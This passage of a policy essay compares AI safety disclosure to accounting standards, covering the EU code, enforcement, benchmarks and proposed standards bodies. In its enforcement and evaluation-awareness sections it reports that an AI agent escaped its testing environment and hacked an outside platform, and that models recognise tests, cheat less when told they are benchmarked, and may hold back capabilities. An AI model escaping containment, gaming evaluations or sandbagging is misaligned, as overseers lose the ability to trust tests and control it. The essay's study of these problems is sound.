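| Funding | Contributions, licensing and other income | EU budget |

There was no vote and no dissents were published, so readers can't tell whether the 13 experts were nearly unanimous on outside testing or badly split. Participants who disagreed could only complain in public or leave. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left in March 2025 because it thought the drafts did too little to protect access to reliable information.

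The code and accounting standards also differ in who helps interpret them. The code's signatories formed the taskforce to help apply it consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. Its members know which passages are hard to apply, but they are also the companies that must follow the resulting interpretations. The IASB's committee includes people from companies that prepare accounts, but also auditors and others.

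The European Commission has also published more detailed advice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes developers' commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. It considers the ordinary meaning of the commitment's words, its purpose and the surrounding law, and then offers a checklist. The legal analysis resembles an IASB agenda decision, but a checklist can easily add a requirement that goes beyond the commitment's wording, which an agenda decision can't do.

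The code's drafters worked quickly, taking eight months from first draft to final text, compared with 15 for the ISSB's climate standard. This was possible partly because they asked developers to choose and justify their own measurements. George May proposed much the same for company accounts in 1932. The EU's version is stricter, because a regulator can examine the methods and demand better ones, but it gives outsiders little help in comparing two models.

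### Too close to industry, or too hard on it?

Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs during the drafting. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while most other participants had to make their case in crowded online meetings. Some lawmakers who had negotiated the act also protested that the third draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

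The Commission's reason was that providers would have to apply the code, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. The act also distinguishes providers, whom the AI Office may invite to take part in drawing up a code, from civil society and academics, who "may support the process".

Separate meetings with companies are defensible. The IASB tests drafts on companies too, but it also seeks out investors and debates the issues in public. In the EU process, the people deciding did not debate publicly in the same way, so critics could not check how much the workshops had influenced them. The minutes would show what companies asked for, but not why the chairs agreed to it.

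Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. The US government had sent the Commission objections in April. But according to the code's text, as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, it helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones".

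That answer is only partly convincing. Outside evaluation is hard to find in the text of Article 55, even if it is a sensible way to carry out the duty to evaluate. But much of the chapter reflects what companies had already said they did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen companies and, for most of the measures, finds relevant passages from at least five of them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, nevertheless considers the final chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Both can be right, because many companies may each follow a few of the measures while none follows them all, and staff may not act on what their company's policy says.

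### Who signed

The code had 26 initial signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's page now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is absent, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

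Most leading Western developers therefore accepted the code voluntarily, probably in part because not signing is harder. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must devise its own way to prove that it meets them and can expect more questions from the AI Office. This legal backing gives the code more force than STREAM, the voluntary standard for reporting evaluations, which no law supports.

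### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for their first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

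The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

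Incidents during the summer were a more difficult test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The disputed commitment on outside testing is therefore one of the first things the regulator is checking.

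*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

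It's unclear whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But it creates no new legal duties, so the Commission would struggle to fine a company for breaking the code during a test that the act doesn't cover.

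Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. A New York Times report, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

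Four months of enforcement is too little to tell whether the code makes models safer, but it has shown that a regulator can turn a company's incomplete answer into a legal demand, which no private standard-setter can do. The AI Office still has to judge each developer's evidence against methods the developer chose, which takes more expert time than checking a figure against a common rule.

### Updates and the slower route

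The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. That is frequent for an accounting standard but slow for AI, where developers release new models every few months.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) compensates by requiring developers to use methods that are "at least the state of the art" in most cases. A developer can't keep using an obsolete test just because the code hasn't changed. But developers may disagree about what the state of the art is and move to a new test at different times.

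The act lets providers rely on the code only until Europe has a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested and formally recognized. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the act the standard covers. This status is closer than the code's to the one the SEC gives FASB's standards.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards organizations, write these standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by April 30, 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline, and its first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, came six months after the whole set was due. The delay contributed to the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, some of which now apply from December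 2027 instead of August 2026.

The procedure explains some of the delay. National delegations seek consensus on each draft, the public normally has 12 weeks to comment, and the national bodies then vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip a second vote on the late standards if the first was favorable. The subject is also broad, because the same standards have to work for software in hospitals, schools and banks.

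Companies have also been closely involved in the slower route, through CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the two bodies' joint committee came from companies or consultancies. Both European processes depended heavily on industry's knowledge, but CEN and CENELEC at least put the decision to a vote of national bodies, while the code's 13 experts never had to record a vote.

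## Where does the accounting comparison fail?

Europe's drafters had to write rules for measurements that nobody has agreed on, which raises doubts about accounting as a model. AI evaluators lack the ledgers, common unit and centuries of practice that accountants started with. Some of these differences are more serious than others.

| Difference | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| AI evaluation is a young practice | Accounting had a similar problem |
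| Some results are dangerous to publish | Finance has a milder version of the problem |
| Safety results have no common unit and no double entry | Changes the design of a standard |
| Tests wear out in months | Changes the design of a standard |
| There are few frontier developers | Changes the design of a standard |
| Models may behave differently when tested | Defeats the comparison for some claims |
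| Much of the harm falls on outsiders | Defeats the idea that markets will enforce the rules |

### A young practice

O'Reilly (2025) points out in *One Year Later* that the accountants who began writing common rules after 1929 were standardizing methods businesses had used for centuries. But developers have been testing models for dangerous capabilities for only a few years. UK AISI accepts that its field isn't ready for formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several practices for managing its risks, and proposes developing best practice before formal standards.

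The AI Disclosures Project, which technology publisher Tim O'Reilly co-directs at the Social Science Research Council, tried to follow the accounting model directly. In 2024 it set out to lay the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". It planned to learn which measures responsible companies used to run their AI systems and turn the best of them into disclosure standards.

AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) argued in March that disclosure standards evolve, and that AI's should start from a minimal set. That August, the project admitted that it "didn't get very far initially" because it had struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It had also noticed that technology companies already monitor their systems through logs and internal dashboards, which regulators and auditors could use, and it had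 become interested in protocols, the rules by which programs exchange information. A protocol can require each program to disclose certain facts before another will interact with it, as web browsers and servers already do.

The project changed its method more than its aim, which was still to establish common principles. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) restated that aim two months later. The project's difficulties are modest evidence against the accounting model, because it was run by one small research group without a standard-setter's staff or the SEC's backing. Even with logs, the hardest problem would remain. They can show that a filter blocked 900 of 1,000 requests, but someone still has to decide which requests were dangerous.

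Long practice also helped accountants less than one might expect, because it left them with too many accepted methods. The ISSB wrote standards without long practice to draw on, so a young field can have standards too. They should probably cover only a few measures at first.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer can publish that conclusion, but publishing the answers that support it would be reckless. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they would with a profit figure that came with detailed accounts.

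Finance also keeps some information confidential. American bank supervisors rate each bank's condition from 1 to 5 and forbid it to disclose the rating, partly because a bad one could start a run, but the bank still publishes full accounts. The AI Disclosures Project draws a similar lesson from accounting and says companies can make some disclosures only to trusted intermediaries, as the EU's code already allows. When a developer withholds more from the public, the public has to rely more on whoever checks the confidential version.

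### No common unit and no second entry

A company can add a factory, a patent and a bank balance together because it values all three in money. Under double entry, bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals must balance. A company that invents a $1 million sale must therefore also invent $1 million of cash or customer debt, which an auditor can check with the bank or the customer.

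Double-entry bookkeeping helped to expose WorldCom in 2002. The company had kept $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs out of its expenses. It had to record the amount somewhere, so it listed the costs as assets, where internal auditors found entries that nobody could support with documents. If an AI developer leaves 50 successful attacks out of a report, it doesn't have to account for them anywhere else.

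Percentage scores are not a common unit, even when they come from the same test. ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. A harness, the software that connects a model to the test, can change the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for such features.

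Both figures are legitimate, but people soon mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, much as the ISSB requires one method for reporting electricity emissions and allows a second alongside it.

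One possible answer is an index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities score, which put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On software tests alone the order reverses, with Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. Epoch also gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two newer models that lead the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

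A safety index would be harder to build, because nobody knows how many failed biology filters are as bad as one break-in to a computer network. Developers tend to use grades instead. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which shows the direction of the change but not its size.

The best reply is that measuring in money hides disagreements of its own, such as whether a company's bitcoin is worth $10 million or $14 million. Investors also read more than the profit figure. A safety standard could require several separate measures without combining them into a total.

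Double entry is harder to replace, but a standard could copy part of how it works. Suppose a developer registers 1,000 attacks with an outside body before a test. Its report would then have to list each one as stopped, successful or excluded for a stated reason. An auditor could compare the total with the computing provider's usage records, which the testing team doesn't control. Leaving out 50 attacks would create a discrepancy, but recording 50 successful attacks as stopped would not.

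### Tests that wear out

FASB and the IASB spent twelve years on their revenue standard, while FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted fourteen months as a benchmark. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 and suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The table uses scores from a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), and from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

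| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. A saturated test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. If such a test measured a dangerous capability, developers could not use it to show that a new model was below a threshold.

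The test also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. Errors may therefore explain some of the jump from 38% to 83%, though not the score of 97.6% on the corrected problems.

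Like the SEC's rule on technology for estimating oil reserves, a standard could set conditions that any acceptable test must meet instead of naming a test. FrontierMath's successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), shows that such conditions can carry over to harder material. It gives every model the same 68 unsolved problems and the same budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%.

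A reader following one headline figure might wrongly conclude that Astra got worse at mathematics between the two tests. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They link the old series to the new one by calculating both for the same period. An AI board could require developers to run the old and new tests on the same model for at least one release. The overlap has to come before the old test saturates, so the board would need to prepare the replacement early.

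### Few developers, little data

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid the fee that supports FASB. Six companies signed the White House accord. With so few companies, an AI standard-setter has little experience to learn from, especially about rare disasters.

Suppose each company has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Even if that chance were 39%, six companies would all get through the year without one about one time in twenty. For 8,706 companies to have the same odds of a clean year, each company's chance would have to be about 0.03%. A year without a catastrophe among six developers is therefore almost no evidence that they are safe, so a standard can't rely on their record in place of tests.

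Each developer also has more influence over standard-setting than an ordinary company has over FASB. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and before the revision it had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, so there is no sign that access helped it. But a board that depended on one developer for money and test material would find it hard to refuse that developer's requests.

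Having only a few AI developers also has advantages. An AI board could try out a draft rule at every company it affects, which FASB can't do. It could also have one evaluator run the same test on every important model, as Gray Swan already does. With so few developers, the board has reason to spend more on fieldwork and common testing than accounting boards do, and to limit any one developer's share of its funding and seats.

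### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas counting the goods in a warehouse doesn't change how many there are. An evaluator could therefore follow every rule and still get a result that doesn't apply to ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show that models can recognize tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they act on it.

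Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence lowered the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done over a couple of days in one environment, very tentative. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

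A model's statements may be a poor guide to whether it knows it is being tested, however. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has therefore looked for signs of this awareness inside its models. It reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

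*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Financial auditors do something similar, called a disclaimer of opinion, when they can't get enough evidence. But auditors are usually missing records that exist or should exist, whereas the AI evaluator had the model's answers and couldn't tell what they meant.

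Car regulators have dealt with a closer parallel. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. After the scandal broke in 2015, the EU added tests on the road. AI evaluators can likewise use material from real conversations, for example by removing a model's last reply and having the new model write another. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, traces of the original model still affected how test-like a conversation looked.

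*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that researchers have adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can do this only if the developer grants access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognized a test.

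For now, the comparison fails for claims that a model will behave well, because the model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Li and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how often their models recognized the tests, and a standard can require this, but the disclosure doesn't make a doubtful result reliable. The problem doesn't affect claims about what the developer did, such as which version it tested. It also doesn't affect most findings of danger, because a model that completes a harmful task in a test has shown that it can do it. A model that fails the task may be unable to do it or may be holding back.

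### Harm to people outside the market

An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares, and a lender can charge more interest. Companies therefore have some reason to report credibly even if no regulator makes them. The people whom an AI-assisted attack would injure can't put the same financial pressure on an AI developer whose safety disclosures they distrust.

Ilan Strauss, the AI Disclosures Project's other director, proposes to work through investors anyway. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* proposes basing oversight on how AI affects a company's operations, customers and earnings, because courts and boards already understand those terms. This approach would use existing laws but, like the ISSB's standards, would leave out some harm to outsiders. Strauss concedes that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk.

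The strongest evidence that disclosure can help people who own no shares comes from pollution reporting. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report publicly how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals they release, so neighbors and journalists can see which plants release the most. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by almost half, though some of the drop came from changes in how factories estimated them. But Congress made these reports compulsory, and the government could fine factories that didn't file them. An AI standard would need similar backing, because its main users can't punish a bad report by moving their money.

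### What Enron did with a 3% rule

All these objections assume that accounting standards work well in accounting. The collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001 is the usual evidence that they don't.

Enron kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate partnerships. Under the guidance of the time, a company could generally leave such a partnership out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the partnership and had put in at least 3% of its capital. Suppose a partnership held $100 million of assets, financed by a $97 million loan and $3 million from that investor. Even if the sponsoring company had promised to protect the lender from losses, it could follow the rule and omit the $97 million, which would hide most of the risk.

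Enron also broke the rule, because part of the supposed outside investment in a partnership called Chewco wasn't at risk. Correcting the accounts for Chewco and a related partnership removed about $400 million of reported profit over four years. So the rule allowed misleading accounts, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also missed a violation of it.

In January 2003, FASB replaced the percentage test for many such entities with a test of who would bear most of the losses. Later that year, SEC staff concluded that numerical thresholds and exceptions helped companies get around the purpose of a standard. They recommended standards with a clear objective and enough detail to apply it.

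A safety standard could have the same weakness. If it counted only the first ten attempts, a developer could design a filter that was strict for ten attempts and lax afterwards, and still comply fully. The standard should state its purpose, and auditors should have to object when a compliant figure is misleading. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 1969, when it upheld three accountants' convictions and held that following accepted accounting principles was not a complete defense.

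### Standards without enforcement

Common standards may not make accounts more comparable when enforcement is weak. *Incentives Versus Standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) examined Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whose rules drew on British, American and international standards. Companies there were still slow to report losses, which the study attributed to the incentives of managers and auditors.

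The EU's switch to the IASB's standards in 2005 was a larger test. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, found that shares became easier to trade in five countries that tightened enforcement at about the same time, with little sign of a benefit elsewhere. Ease of trading is only an indirect sign of better accounts. Cascino and Gassen (2015) measured comparability more directly in *What Drives the Comparability Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption?* and found that the switch had a marginal effect overall. Only companies with strong incentives to comply produced substantially more comparable accounts, and the gains were larger in countries with tighter enforcement.

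By contrast, Yip and Young (2012), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Improve Information Comparability?*, studied 17 European countries and concluded that adoption did improve comparability. The studies used different measures and companies. All of Europe also had some enforcement, so none of them shows what a standard achieves without it. Together they suggest that common rules can help, but that the benefit depends heavily on whether companies have a reason to follow them. STREAM and the other voluntary reporting rules for AI give developers little reason to comply.

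## Which institution could write the criteria for AI safety claims?

The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 would give developers a stronger reason to comply, because most would let an authority keep an unsafe model off the market. They include much less detail on how that authority would measure safety.

### The FINRA-style body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under the SEC's supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board. The Straits Times' *OpenAI,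 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power.

Hassabis wrote that mandatory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio calling for a firmer approach, with a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies meet them.

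The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. The plan left open what the regulator would test, who would pay and what the SEC would do.

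Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, relaying a later report by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

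By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also run tests itself. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

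SAFA would copy FINRA but lack the government supervision that makes FINRA's rules binding. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable, since SAFA would help decide which models need evaluation.

The White House accord, signed days after the SAFA report, did not replace the stalled regulator. The accord's task force has set dates for hiring auditors but has not created a body to write their criteria. Stan notes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Clayton ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the accounting model well.

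In July, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, published the most detailed proposal for an AI body modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would require any organization maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to join. Technical staff would draft the rules, which the board and then a federal supervisor would have to approve before they took effect. Separate enforcement staff would audit each developer's work, from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

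Thomas also considers why an industry body would keep its rules up to date. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The SEC used a similar threat to get accountants to write rules in the 1930s, but SAFA would face no such pressure.

### A federal agency or an international forum

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an institution closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Congress has not created such an agency. In September Amodei also called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, though The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing this.

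An agency's definitions could change with the administration. Thomas points out that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Leadership has already been unsettled at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, so that plan carries some of the same risk, although the president could not remove the private board.

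*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put the government in charge of the criteria. NIST, the national laboratories and agencies responsible for defense, intelligence and health would publish hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would then work on site at the developers. The hazard levels are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. This proposal starts with a common scale, which most other proposals leave for later, but six months is very little time to develop one for risks that nobody yet measures consistently.

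OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed an international counterpart, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. This US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and could use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight on September 22, and Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council the next day, but neither statement set up the forum.

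### Private regulators, auditors and securities law

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball proposed several government-licensed private regulators instead of one. A developer that chose to get certified by one of them would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition among the regulators might produce better methods, but it could also reward the most lenient one. The government's power to revoke licenses would limit this only if officials could tell a lenient test from an efficient one.

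California has adopted part of this idea in Senate Bill 813, which lets each private verifier propose its own methods. A listed company can also choose its auditor, but auditors don't set their own definitions of revenue.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more audit standards can do harm if they are inconsistent and nobody maintains them. They propose a permanent board, which does not yet exist, to develop and update audit methods. It would be closer to the PCAOB, which sets standards for auditors, than to FASB, which sets standards for financial reporting.

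*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. These levels would show readers how thorough an audit was, but they would not make two claims comparable, since both of the earlier 99% figures could pass an audit at the same level. The accord's deadlines require an external auditor but do not specify an assurance level.

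The federal government had considered the accounting model two years earlier. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, called financial assurance an obvious reference point for AI. It judged the SEC's arrangement with FASB and the PCAOB relatively effective. It also collected suggestions from public comments, including:

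- a PCAOB-like board to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and settle conflicts of interest;
- yearly checks of public companies' internal controls over AI, with an auditor's opinion on the results;
- publication of the terms and methods of each AI audit.

The audit firm PwC, which would benefit from more audits, told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as "the gold standard". None of these three suggestions includes an AI equivalent of FASB, and the federal government has not set up the board.

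Securities law already applies to some developers. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed using it to govern AI, since listed companies must tell investors about material risks and can be sued for misleading statements. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which extended the law's reach. But the SEC has no standard measure of model safety, disclosures to investors can omit harm to others, and companies with no public securities have fewer reporting duties.

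| Proposal | Who writes the criteria | Who pays | Who approves them | Who checks | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with government agencies | Mostly industry | Federal overseer | The body | No US release, once testing is mandatory |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organization | Its technical staff | Levy on computing providers | Its board and a federal supervisor | Its enforcement staff | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension for major violations |
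| Treasury plan | The regulator, with AI and financial firms | Unsettled | SEC's role unsettled | The regulator | Unsettled |
| SAFA | SAFA | Presumably its founders | No government body | Outside evaluators, perhaps SAFA too | Unsettled |
| Amodei's agency | Federal agency | Presumably taxpayers | The agency | The agency and outside testers | The agency can block release |
| Altman's forum | US-led forum | Presumably member governments | The forum | The forum | Loss of access to models and markets |
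| Ball's private regulators | Each licensed regulator | Presumably developers | Government licenses each regulator | The regulator the developer chose | Loss of certification and protection from lawsuits |
| Securities law | No safety criteria; general SEC rules | Companies bear their own costs | SEC | SEC reviews filings | Lawsuits by the SEC or investors |

### Why FINRA is not FASB for brokers

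Most of these proposals would create an organization that polices developers. FINRA is a natural precedent for such an organization, but a poor one for a body that writes reporting rules.

| | FINRA | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow its rules | Brokerage firms, which have to join, and their staff | Companies that report under GAAP; FASB has no members |
| What the rules cover | How firms and brokers behave | How companies measure and present their finances |
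| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Seven full-time members who give up other business ties |
| Role of the SEC | Approves rules, can amend them and hears appeals | Recognizes FASB's standards as a whole and can override one |
| If someone breaks a rule | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them | FASB can do nothing; the auditor may object and the SEC may sue |

FINRA also depends on FASB's work. Brokers prepare their annual accounts under GAAP, and the test of whether a firm has enough capital starts from its GAAP net worth. FINRA can therefore discipline a firm for having too little capital without first negotiating with it over what counts as an asset.

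An AI body that set both the measure and the limit would have to negotiate over them together. Suppose it forbids releasing a model if more than 10% of simulated attackers get dangerous help within ten attempts. A developer tests 1,000 attackers and 120 succeed, so the model fails at 12%. The body could raise its limit to 12%, and everyone would see that it had become more lenient. It could instead stop counting partial answers. If 20 of the 120 attackers got only partial answers, the model would now score 10% and pass under the same limit.

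There may be good reasons to exclude partial answers, but developers waiting to release their models would push for that change whatever its merits. A separate reporting board would still face lobbying, as FASB does. But it would have no release decision of its own to protect, and a regulator that wanted to allow the release would have to change the limit openly.

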